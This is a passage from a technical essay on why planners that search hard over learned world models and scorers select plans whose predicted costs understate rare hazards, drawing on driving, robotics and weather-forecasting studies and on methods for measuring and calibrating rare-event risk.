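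The main theorem is that on a large enough set of policies, such a pair always exists unless the predictor ranks every policy correctly or gives them all the same cost. A set is large enough if it contains some policy together with every policy reached by slightly changing that policy's action probabilities in any of the states. In the proof, if a small change to a policy lowers the predicted cost and raises the true cost, the policies before and after the change are a pair in the wrong order. If no such change exists anywhere, the two costs always fall together, so the predictor must rank all policies correctly.

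The result also holds for the set of all policies within a given distance of the best one, however small that distance is, so considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem. But the policies in a wrongly ordered pair may differ by a trivial amount, and the theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions. It also doesn't cover a planner that compares a fixed list of 1,000 action sequences. An imperfect predictor might order a finite list correctly, and nobody has found simple conditions that determine when this is possible.

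### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has a more practical result about how large the mistakes can be. Choose a tolerance τ, measured as a share of the range of costs in a single step. If a collision costs 100,000 and the lowest cost is 0, a tolerance of 0.1 is 10,000. The *safe horizon* is the longest horizon time, 1/(1 − γ), for which there can be no pair of policies where the true difference and the opposite predicted difference both exceed the tolerance. With a transition error of at most ε at every state and action, it is

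H_safe = ½ × [1 + τ + √((1 − τ)² + 4τ/ε)]

The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma. It can't be improved without further assumptions, because a predictor that confuses a safe action with a slightly risky one reaches the limit.

A transition error of 0.001 would be very good for a learned predictor. With that error, the safe horizon is 10.6 steps at a tolerance of 0.1, but only 1.1 steps at a tolerance of 0.0001. A horizon of 1.1 steps means that γ is about 0.08, so the planner would hardly plan ahead, weighting a collision at the next step by 8% and one two steps ahead by less than 1%.

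For a severe hazard, the small tolerance is the relevant one. In the example of the fast and slow plans, the ordinary costs differed by 10, which is 0.0001 of a collision. A tolerance of 0.1 would allow mistakes a thousand times larger. The true loss can exceed the tolerance, since the theorem only rules out both differences being large at once. If the predictor rates two policies as almost equal, the one it prefers can be worse by up to twice the tolerance, or 20,000, which is equivalent to an added one-in-five chance of a collision.

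Extending the horizon to 10 steps with the small tolerance would require a transition error of about 1 in 900,000. As with the simulation lemma, this is a worst case, and to apply it to rare collisions one must already know the predictor's error on them.

### What happens when planners search harder

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the effect of harder search directly. Their set-up is the reverse of LeCun's. The planner forecasts with an exact simulator, but a network trained on people's preferences scores the outcomes, so all the error is in the scoring. The set-up is therefore only an analogue of a planner with a fixed cost function and a learned predictor.

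At each step, the planner starts with a plan from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. It draws 256 random variations on that plan, each 20 steps long, and averages them, giving more weight to plans with higher scores. A gentle search weights the plans fairly evenly, while a hard search gives most of the weight to the best-scoring plans. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

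| Task and training labels | Imitation policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

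Going from gentle to hard search lowered the true reward in every row. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, hard search does badly even with the true reward, because the planner looks only 20 steps ahead and the robot falls over after that. On the other tasks, the learned scorer caused the drop. With the human labels, the robot opened the drawer in all 20 gentle runs but in none of the 20 hard runs, where it pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

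A standard accuracy test did not reveal the problem. The scorer trained on human labels agreed with 97% of the human judgements held back for testing, the best of any scorer in the study. The one trained on 500 synthetic labels was 88% accurate, but across the planner's 256 proposals its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. The proposals are all variations on one plan, so ranking them requires finer distinctions than ranking the recorded examples. Comparing several scorers was also misleading, because five scorers trained on the same labels made many of the same mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

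Bakshi and Bose also derive a limit on how far selection can mislead a planner. Let σ be the standard deviation of the errors across *N* plans. If the planner takes the single plan with the best score, the error on that plan can differ from the average error by at most

σ × √(*N* − 1)

The algebra is the same whether the errors come from a scorer or a predictor. With 1,000 plans and normal errors, the selected plan's error typically differs from the average error by 3.2σ, as in the optimizer's curse. The largest possible difference for a given σ is 31.6σ. It occurs when the planner selects a plan with a missed hazard and the predictor is right about the other 999. If the predictor leaves a cost of 100,000 out of that plan, the average error is 100 and σ is about 3,160. The selected plan's error then differs from the average by 99,900, or 31.6σ.

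### Exploited predictors

Learned predictors with a known reward have shown similar failures. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained predictors for five simulated tasks and compared planning with them to planning with the simulator itself. One task is to catch a ball in a cup, with the ball attached by a string. The predictors handled collisions correctly on ordinary sequences of actions, but during planning the search found sequences for which they predicted that the ball would pass straight through the bottom of the cup. A test on recorded sequences would not have found this error, because the recorded actions were not chosen by searching for a way through the cup.

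The predictors for a humanoid robot were much worse, and the planner found actions that left the robot floating in mid-air. Across the tasks, planners often overestimated the reward they would get when they used learned predictors, but rarely when they used the simulator. Yet on four of the five tasks, planning with the best learned predictors worked nearly as well as planning with the simulator. Planners exploited prediction errors mostly near contacts, including collisions, where a tiny change in the action has a large effect on what happens.

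Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, looked for prediction errors near actions whose outcomes they already knew. They took 10,000 recorded moves from each of four simulated tasks. Keeping each move's starting point and recorded outcome fixed, they adjusted the action slightly in the direction that should bring the predictor's forecast closer to that outcome. When the adjustment reduced the forecast error, they tried the new action in the simulator, running 1,000 such trials for each combination of predictor, task and adjustment size. On average, the new actions missed the recorded outcome, and larger adjustments missed by more. If the recorded outcome had been the goal, the planner would have ranked these new actions above the original action that had reached it.

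Part of this result is unavoidable. No action can do better than the recorded one, which reproduces its own outcome, so a predictor with any remaining error will usually prefer some neighbouring action. When the researchers added a training penalty for ranking such neighbours above the recorded action, planning improved for both predictors on every task, which is better evidence that these preferences matter. The largest gain was from 82% to 96% success on a strict version of a task of moving between two rooms. The other gains ranged from 0.2 to about 6 percentage points. The researchers tuned the settings for each task.

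### When more search helps

Planners can still benefit from searching hard. Bakshi and Bose found that on a window-opening task, hard search raised the true reward from 295 to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels. On the drawer task, hard search helped when the scorer had 2,000 labels but not when it had 500. On the plate task, even 2,000 labels were not enough.

They also ran the version closest to LeCun's design, with a learned predictor and the true reward. Hard search scored 688 on HalfCheetah and 1,013 on the drawer, compared with 412 and 898 for the imitation policy alone. The exact simulator would have given 980 and 1,090, so the predictor's errors lowered the scores, but search still clearly improved on the imitation policy. Neither task involves a rare disaster, though.

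Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, asked how many failures the planner causes. They used three published predictors and three tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, passing a wall and crossing a maze. The standard cross-entropy planner for these predictors draws each small action independently. Successive random actions largely cancel out, so the planner rarely tries a sustained movement in one direction. The researchers changed it to draw one action and hold it, usually for five steps, which matches how the predictors read actions.

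With the same predictors, costs and number of forecasts, the new planner reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore avoidable without improving the predictor. Yin and colleagues call these search errors, a category that includes both overlooking a good plan and choosing an overrated one. Here the original planner seems to have been overlooking good plans. On the 24 block-pushing tasks they checked, the new planner found plans with both a lower predicted cost and a lower true cost.

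The same change did harm in another planner. This one carries out the single plan with the lowest predicted cost, whereas the cross-entropy planner averages its best 30 or so. Holding each action helped it on the wall and the maze, but on block-pushing its successes fell from 52 to 34 out of 96. The figures for the 24 tasks show why:

| Planner, with held actions | Median predicted cost | Median true cost | Movements outside the range of the training data |
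|---|---|---|---|
| Averages its best plans | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.7% |
| Takes the single best plan | 0.132 | 0.535 | 35.4% |

Both planners used the same predictor on the same tasks. The predictions were nearly right for the first planner, but for the second the true cost was four times the predicted cost. The first planner averaged similar plans, which kept it close to the predictor's training data. The second chose extreme movements that were absent from that data and happened to have low predicted costs.

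### Measuring error on the chosen plans

A predictor's error therefore depends on the planner that uses it. Engineers have to measure the error on the plans that their own planner selects, by carrying out those plans, in a simulator if they are dangerous, and comparing the predicted cost with the true one. They need to measure it again after changing the planner, even if the predictor stays the same. In the example of the missed hazards, increasing the number of plans from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the chance of a collision from 40% to over 99% with the same predictor.

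Data from the planner's choices are also useful for training. Bakshi and Bose used half of a 500-label budget for the drawer task on episodes that the planner had produced. The average reward under hard search rose from 504 to 834.

Testing the selected plans can take far less work than testing plans at random. In the 1,000-plan example, an engineer who checked random plans against the predictor would find one missed collision in every 2,000 on average. If the engineer instead ran the planner on ten separate problems of the same kind and tested the plans it chose, the chance of seeing at least one collision would be over 99%. The advantage shrinks as the planner gets safer. If the chosen plan led to a collision only once in 100,000 problems, ten trials would almost certainly show no collisions.

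## Why learned predictors understate rare harm

Learned predictors could in principle invent hazards as often as they miss them, but in practice they mostly miss them. Recorded data contain few hazards, common training methods average out rare outcomes, and statistical models tend to underestimate probabilities when they have few events to learn from. The planner's search explains how a hazard the predictor has already missed ends up in the chosen plan.

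### Recordings of accidents that people avoided

Dangerous interactions are rare even in large driving logs, as Zeng and Dong (2026) note in their survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), engineers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison argue that scarcity is only part of the problem. The dangerous moments that logs do contain nearly always end safely, because the driver or safety operator stepped in.

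Suppose a log contains 1,000 occasions when the car ahead braked hard, and each time the driver braked too and nobody crashed. A planner then evaluates a plan in which the car doesn't brake. The log has no example of this, so the predictor has to extrapolate from 1,000 cases in which the gap between the cars stayed open. Those cases don't show whether the gap stayed open because the driver braked or would have stayed open anyway, and another million recordings of the same kind wouldn't either.

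The Wisconsin engineers tested two existing predictors, Vista and GEM, which generate video of what a car's camera would see if the car followed a given path. For each of 100 real accidents involving the car with the camera, they gave both predictors one frame and the car's recorded path, but nothing about how other road users would move. Human judges then recorded whether each video showed a collision, without knowing which predictor had made it.

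Vista forecast the collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12% when the forecasts started half a second before impact. Both did worse when the forecasts started earlier, up to two seconds before impact. The engineers' own predictor, trained on accident videos as well as ordinary driving, forecast 86% of the collisions from half a second before impact.

In the videos Vista and GEM generated, the collision was most often avoided because the car left the path it had been given, for example by slowing down or stopping. In other videos, the two vehicles moved at matching speeds, so the gap never closed, or the whole scene froze. These two groups account for nearly two-thirds of the scenes. In the remaining videos without a collision, the other road user changed speed or direction, or faded from view. When a van crossed the car's path, the van vanished in Vista's video and the car stopped in GEM's.

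A forecast that departs from the given path is especially bad for planning. If the planner submits a plan to keep going and the predictor returns the outcome of a plan to stop, the cost function scores the wrong plan. A predictor trained on logs of careful drivers is likely to make this error, because cars in those logs slow down when they are in danger.

The comparison somewhat favours the new predictor, because its training videos came from the same collection as the test accidents. It might have learned only that such footage ends in a crash. To check, the engineers ran all three predictors on 50 collision-free clips from that collection. The new one forecast a false collision in 8% of them, and Vista and GEM in 2%. On 100 clips of routine driving from another dataset, none forecast false collisions in more than 1%. The samples are small (8% is four clips), but the difference between 8%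 and 86% is too large for the footage alone to explain.

### Whether better forecasts led to better choices

The engineers then used the forecasts to choose between plans. They selected 200 recorded scenes in which two driving systems had proposed different plans and only one plan succeeded under the scoring rules of NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. They scored every predicted video with the same formula, which covered collisions, safety margin, progress and comfort. Choosing with Vista's forecasts gave an average benchmark score of 0.637, and choosing with the new predictor's gave 0.783. Always picking the better plan would have scored 0.959, and choosing at random would have scored at least 0.48.

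The engineers also ran six trials with a real van, driven by a safety operator, and a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. Afterwards they tested each predictor on five moments from before the dummy started crossing and five from after. At each moment the choice was between driving on and braking, and the operator's action counted as correct.

| Stage | Correct choice | Vista | Predictor with accident training |
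|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dummy crosses | Drive on | 100% | 90% |
| After it starts to cross | Brake | 30% | 100% |

All three of the new predictor's errors came at the last moment before the dummy moved, and they would have made the van brake slightly early. Vista's errors would have made it keep driving towards the dummy. This is encouraging, but six trials on one route give little evidence of how often the new predictor would fail in traffic, and it never controlled the van. The predictor also takes 23 seconds to generate one video, so a cross-entropy planner that needs 10,000 forecasts for a single action would take more than two and a half days to choose it.

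A predictor that forecasts 86% of collisions is also not accurate enough for a planner that searches widely. In the earlier example with ten hazardous plans among 1,000, a 14% chance of missing each hazard would mean a 78% chance of a collision.

### Forecasts that average the collision away

A second cause would remain even with unlimited data. Many predictors learn by minimising squared error, and the single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes.

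Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb has a 1% chance of stepping three metres into the road, where the car would hit her, and otherwise stays put. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is her mean position, three centimetres from the kerb. The cost there is zero because the car would not hit her, but if a collision costs 100,000, the expected cost is 1% of that, or 1,000. The planner calculates *c*(E[*s*]), the cost of the average state, when it needs E[*c*(*s*)], the average of the costs. The two can differ greatly when the cost is zero almost everywhere and enormous in a few places.

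A predictor can avoid this by forecasting a whole distribution or generating several possible futures. Vista and GEM already sample possible futures, so averaging probably doesn't explain why their predictions lack collisions. But with sampling, the planner would need about 300 samples of that one plan to have a 95% chance of seeing the pedestrian step out at least once.

### Too few events to learn from

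Suppose a hazard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each run, and the data contain 500 runs. The data have a 61% chance of containing no hazards, in which case counting gives an estimated probability of zero. Counting is right on average, because datasets that contain a hazard give estimates that are too high. But an engineer has only one dataset, and a planner comparing many plans will favour the ones whose estimates are zero.

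More elaborate models can underestimate the probability of rare events even on average. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) showed that this happens with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of an event from measurements of a situation, and that the error can matter even with thousands of observations. Their data on international conflict had 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. Roughly speaking, a few events reveal only part of the range of conditions in which such events happen, so the model underestimates that range.

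Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, explained that the number of events matters, not their percentage. In a sample of 100,000 cases, 20 events may leave substantial bias, but 2,000 are plenty. Allison told a reader with two events that "you really can't do anything useful". The slow plan's collision has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so collecting even 200 events would take about 20 million runs.

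One correction for the bias is penalised likelihood, which Allison recommends. For a simple event rate, it amounts to adding half an event and half a non-event to the data. With no hazards in 500 runs, it gives an estimate of about 1 in 1,000 instead of zero. This matches the true probability in this example, but the estimate would be the same if the true probability were 1 in 100,000. The correction is therefore a cautious default, and measuring the probability requires more events. King and Zeng's result concerns logistic regression, so large neural networks may err by a different amount.

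### Cyclones and record heat

Weather forecasting is a useful independent test. Learned models now compete with physics-based ones, which calculate the weather from equations of motion and heat. Weather records also don't have the survivorship bias of driving logs, because people can't avert a cyclone at the last moment the way a driver can avert a crash.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, directly tested the effect of missing events. They trained FourCastNet, a learned model, on weather from 1979 to 2015, then trained it again from scratch after removing every moment with a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or stronger. They trained a third version after removing the same amount of data at random but keeping the strong cyclones. They tested all three on 20 Category 5 cyclones from later years.

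Lower pressure at a cyclone's centre means a stronger storm. Category 5 here meant a pressure below 970 hectopascals, and the reduced training set contained no tropical pressure below 988. The model trained on it almost never forecast pressures below 980. When the researchers started it from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in its output indicated an error. Yet all three versions scored about the same on global weather, and the reduced version forecast the cyclones' tracks about as well as the others.

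The models could learn from similar events elsewhere. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from the training data, forecasts for that ocean were much better than when they removed strong cyclones everywhere. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure did not help, apparently because they form and grow by different processes.

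The evidence on more ordinary extremes is disputed. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three learned models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A record was a value more extreme than any at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. About 1 in 1,100 of the temperatures tested for 2020 was a heat record. The learned models were mostly more accurate over all the data, but HRES was better on record heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time. The further an event went beyond the old record, the more the learned models underestimated it. They also tended to fail on the same events.

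Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that this comparison is unfair. The three learned models were trained on squared error, so they forecast an average, which mutes extremes, whereas HRES forecasts one physically possible course of the weather. Wessel and colleagues instead compared *ensembles*, sets of 50 or more forecasts that together express probabilities, for heat over land in 2022. The table's last column divides the number of records that occurred by the number forecast, so a figure above 1 means that too few records were forecast.

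| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Observed records ÷ forecast records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast (learned) | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The learned ensembles were clearly better than the physics-based one, and their probabilities for record heat were close to the observed frequencies. Their advantage was smaller in comparisons with weather-station measurements, where the learned ensembles missed 50–52% of records entirely and the physics-based one missed 62–63%. The results were mixed against ERA5, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues used for most of their tests. Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year, and they do not rule out that learned models perform poorly beyond their training data.

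Much of the deficit in record heat therefore seems to have come from averaging, and forecasting probabilities largely removes it. Cyclone winds are harder to predict. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that WeatherNext 2 (research name FGN) gave better probabilities for a storm's position than the physics-based ensemble in about 90% of the 41 storms they compared from 2025. But both WeatherNext 2 and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. Temperature varies smoothly and provides many extreme values to learn from, whereas a cyclone's peak wind occupies a tiny area and provides few.

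StormGen, a rainfall-generating model described in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), may be an exception to the failure on unseen storms. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm windows from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and report that storms generated from their opening rainfall agreed with the real ones. However, they also instructed StormGen to generate an extreme storm, while a planner's predictor has to infer that an extreme outcome is possible without that instruction.

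### Training on more hazards

The most direct remedy is to add hazards to the training data, as the Wisconsin engineers did with 6,194 crash clips. After they repeated some clips to balance turns against straight driving, crashes made up 41% of the training samples. Dashboard cameras have recorded thousands of accidents, but a video predictor for planning also needs the car's path, which the engineers had to estimate from the footage.

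Most robots and industrial plants have no such archive. Simulation can supply events that nobody has recorded, if the simulator represents them properly. *NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) proposes training regional weather models on physics-based simulations of extreme events. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start from a real storm and search for small changes to the initial weather that would have made it worse. They turned Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm that hit the US East Coast as Hurricane Sandy did, but with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. A predictor trained on such storms will inherit any mistakes in the model that produced them.

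Engineers can also give important parts of the data more weight. Most of a driving video is road, buildings and sky, so a predictor can have a low average error and still predict pedestrians badly. The Wisconsin engineers kept a weight of one on every part of the picture and added weight where there were other road users. When they prescribed a road user's path, the predictor followed it more closely with this weighting, especially for pedestrians. That test doesn't show how much the weighting contributed to the 86%. The weighting also requires labels for where the road users are, and, as Sun and colleagues point out, no weighting can help with an event that is absent from the data.

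Another approach is to collect new data where it will help most. WAKER, a method from Marc Rigter and colleagues, explores many simulated environments and returns most often to those where it estimates the predictor's error to be largest. Output-weighted sampling, which Themistoklis Sapsis and others developed, prioritises test conditions that are reasonably likely to occur, have uncertain predictions and seem to lead to unusual outcomes. Both methods need a safe place to collect data, usually a simulator, and both use the predictor to help choose which conditions to test. If its training data include no examples of a certain kind of collision, the predictor may forecast an ordinary outcome with high confidence, and neither method would then select those conditions for testing. The gridworld predictor that never learned what picking up a key does had a similar gap in its data.

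### Predicting harm too often

These remedies can make the predictor overstate rare harm. Counting every hazard 100 times in training, or keeping every hazard and discarding 99% of the ordinary runs, multiplies the predicted odds of a hazard by 100. The fast plan's predicted collision probability would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11, and the slow plan's from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. The planner would still correctly choose the slow plan, but it would estimate that plan's cost at 110 instead of 11 and might cancel a trip worth making.

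If engineers know how heavily they over-represented hazards, they can divide the predicted odds by the same factor. To study wars, King and Zeng recommend collecting every war and a small random sample of peaceful cases, then correcting the probabilities. This can save up to 99% of the variable cost of data collection. But the two groups must not differ in how they were chosen. King and Zeng's example compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans. The patients also differ in having sought medical care, and a model may treat that as a sign of cancer. Combining crash videos from one collection with ordinary driving from another creates the same risk, so the false-collision test on matching footage was important.

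When real collisions are rare, false forecasts of collisions can outnumber correct ones even if the false-positive rate is low. Suppose 1 in 10,000 short stretches of driving leads to a collision, and a predictor forecasts 86% of those collisions but also forecasts a collision in 1% of the other stretches. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its forecast collisions would be real.

Wrongly ruling out safe plans matters more when few alternatives remain. If a predictor wrongly rules out 8% of 1,000 plans, the planner still has hundreds of safe ones and loses little. But if a self-driving car's predictor mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, it may rule out every plan that keeps the car moving. The car then brakes hard for no reason, and the driver behind may not stop in time.

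## Measuring error on rare events from recorded data

Engineers can use existing recordings to check whether a predictor misses hazards or forecasts too many, but the number of recorded hazards limits what they can learn. Suppose a log contains 1,000 runs of one plan. If the plan's hazard probability is 1 in 100,000, there is a 99% chance that the log contains no hazard. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the chance is still 90%, so the log will rarely show which probability is right. With 100,000 runs, the expected counts are 1 and 10, so the two probabilities become easier to tell apart.

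Even ten events give only a rough estimate. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. For a count of ten, it runs from about 5 to 18. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) used three years of police records for five intersections in Leeds. One intersection had three crashes, or one a year, but the interval for its true rate runs from 0.21 to 2.92 a year. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), even SHRP2, a large study that recorded ordinary people's driving, contains only hundreds of crashes, compared with thousands of near-crashes.

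### Recall, false alarms and precision

*Event recall* is the share of hazards that happened which the predictor also forecast. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe cases in which it forecast a hazard. *Precision* is the share of forecast hazards that happened. Suppose a test covers a million short stretches of driving, 100 of which end in a collision, and the predictor forecasts 90 of the 100. Its precision depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

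| False-alarm rate | Collisions forecast correctly | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The *area under the curve*, or AUC, is a common summary score that hides this. It is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen hazard a higher risk than a randomly chosen safe case. In the first row, 99% of the predictor's alarms are false, yet its AUC is about 0.945, which looks excellent. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of medical risk models, warns that a high AUC can occur alongside mostly false alarms when the outcome is rare.

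The 90% recall is also uncertain. With 90 of 100 collisions forecast, the 95% interval is 82% to 95%. With 9 of 10, it is 55% to almost 100%, and with 900 of 1,000, it is 88% to 92%. In the earlier example of a wide search, the predictor had to miss no more than about one hazard in 10,000. Showing that would take about 30,000 recorded hazards with no misses.

### Testing on more hazards than occur

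Running a predictor on a million stretches, or having people check the results, may cost too much. Engineers can instead test it on all 100 collisions and a random 10,000 of the ordinary stretches, then count each sampled ordinary stretch 100 times. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, the sample will contain about 100 false alarms, which represent about 10,000 in the full data, and the estimate will be close. Importance sampling in simulation uses similar weights.

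At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the sample will contain only about one false alarm. The estimated precision is 100% if the sample contains none, 47% if it contains one, and 31% if it contains two. So engineers also need a large sample of ordinary driving when false alarms are rare. The weighting does not improve the estimate of recall, which still depends on the same 100 collisions.

To set the weights, engineers must know each case's chance of being included in the test. Suppose a car saves every minute that contains hard braking and a random 1% of the other minutes. The minutes with hard braking get a weight of 1 and the others get a weight of 100, including any saved minute in which the car collided without braking. If the car saves only minutes with hard braking, those collisions never enter the data, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

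The weights also have to represent real cases. When hazards are overrepresented in the training data, engineers can divide the predicted odds by the known factor, as described earlier. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that this kind of correction works when engineers raise the share of rare cases by discarding ordinary ones. It doesn't work after SMOTE, which creates artificial rare cases by blending recorded ones, because SMOTE changes what the rare cases look like as well as how common they are.

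### Scoring the probability itself

Recall and false alarms require a cut-off that turns each probability into a yes or a no. But a planner multiplies the probability by a cost, so the number itself matters. Log loss, introduced earlier, scores it directly. So does the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a hazard counts as 1 and its absence as 0. Both scores are *proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected Brier score is

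*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Nobody can avoid the first term. The second is the penalty for being wrong, and it is tiny when both probabilities are tiny.

Log loss needs fewer runs than the Brier score to separate such forecasts. In the fast plan example, the true collision probability is 1 in 1,000 and one predictor assigns 1 in 100,000. Engineers would need about 6,500 runs with log loss, or about 16,000 with the Brier score, for the correct predictor's average advantage to reach twice its standard error. They would expect six or seven collisions in the 6,500 runs. Log loss also gives an infinite penalty to a predictor that assigns zero probability to a hazard that then occurs. This penalty is harsh, but a zero also removes the hazard from the predicted cost.

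### The forecaster's dilemma

A predictor scored only on the occasions when a disaster occurred can get a perfect score by forecasting disaster every time. Event recall has this weakness when engineers look at it alone, since a predictor that always forecasts a collision has a recall of 100%.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes that were partly predictable. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part. A second forecaster ignored it and always forecast the overall distribution of outcomes. A third, the extremist, also knew the predictable part but shifted every forecast up by two and a half standard deviations of the outcomes. In the table, lower scores are better.

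| Forecaster | Score on all outcomes | Score on the largest 5% only | Threshold-weighted score on all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Ignores the predictable part | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist forecaster does best on the extreme cases, even though it is by far the worst overall. This reversal disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster then gets the extreme cases nearly right.

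The last column uses the remedy that Lerch and colleagues discuss, a *threshold-weighted* score:

∫ *w*(*z*) [*F*(*z*) − 1(*y* ≤ *z*)]² d*z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the stated probability that the outcome will be at most *z*, and 1(*y* ≤ *z*) is 1 if the actual outcome *y* was at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score for one threshold, and the integral adds the scores for all thresholds. Engineers choose the weight *w*(*z*) before seeing the outcomes. In the table, it is 1 for thresholds above the 95th percentile and 0 below. The score still includes every case, so each false warning on an ordinary day worsens the extremist's score.

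For a car, *z* could be the speed of impact, with zero for no collision, and the weight could be largest where the cost function rises fastest. If all that matters is whether a collision happens, there is a single threshold and the score reduces to the Brier score. Weighting also doesn't make up for a lack of data. In several simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that a test using ordinary log loss identified the right forecaster at least as well as tests using the weighted scores.

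Sorting results by outcome can mislead even when no forecasters are competing. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that this sorting makes extreme events look underpredicted even if the forecasts are calibrated. For example, a perfect predictor gives the fast plan a collision probability of 1 in 1,000 before each crash. An engineer who reads only the crash files would see that low probability every time and might wrongly conclude that the predictor was broken.

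### Calibration by hazard, horizon and severity

Engineers can avoid this problem by grouping cases according to their forecast probability. A predictor is *calibrated* if hazards occur as often as predicted. Suppose a predictor gives 100,000 stretches a collision probability of about 1 in 10,000 each. If it is calibrated, about ten should end in a collision, and the count will fall between 4 and 17 in about 97% of such tests.

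A predictor can get the total number of collisions right and still make errors that matter to a planner. Suppose the forecasts in this test imply nine collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, and the log contains five of each. Both totals are ten, but the predictor has understated the pedestrian risk by a factor of five, so a planner that uses it will choose paths too close to pedestrians.

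A predictor may also be calibrated for the next second but not for the next five, or for scrapes but not for fatal crashes. So engineers should check each combination of hazard, horizon and severity separately, using the predictor's probability for that combination. This again leaves few events in each group. With three hazards, three horizons and three levels of severity, there are 27 groups, so 100 collisions would average fewer than four per group.

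### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are more common than the rare outcomes themselves, and *extreme value theory* is a way to use them. This branch of statistics extrapolates from the most extreme recorded values to values beyond the record, for instance to estimate how often the sea will rise above a planned wall.

For driving, engineers need a measure of how close each encounter came to a collision. A common choice is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. An encounter counts as a near miss if this time falls below a threshold *u*, such as 1.5 seconds. Let *y* be how far below the threshold it fell. If the threshold is strict enough, the *generalized Pareto distribution* approximates the shortfalls:

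P(shortfall > *y*, given a near miss) = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures how spread out the shortfalls are, and the shape ξ controls how quickly large ones become rare. If ξ is negative, no shortfall can exceed σ/|ξ|. A collision occurs when the time reaches zero, which is a shortfall of *u*, so

hazard probability = P(near miss) × (1 + ξ*u*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Suppose a log has 10,000 encounters, 100 near misses and no collisions, so counting collisions gives an estimated hazard probability of zero. If the best fit is σ = 0.4 seconds and ξ = −0.2, the estimated chance that a near miss becomes a collision is (1 − 0.75)⁵, or about 0.001. Multiplying this by the 1% chance of a near miss gives a hazard probability of about 1 in 100,000.

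The result depends heavily on the shape. With the same σ, a shape of −0.1 gives about 1 in 11,000, while a shape of −0.3 gives exactly zero because the fitted distribution of shortfalls ends at 1.33 seconds. With 100 near misses, the standard error of the shape is about 0.08, so the data can't rule out either value.

The Leeds study shows how unstable such fits can be. Liu and colleagues used a learned model of how people drive to simulate five hours of traffic at each intersection, then extrapolated crash rates from the near misses. At one intersection, where the actual rate was 1 crash a year, they got 1.79 when they fitted each hour separately and averaged the results, but 0.01 when they fitted all five hours together.

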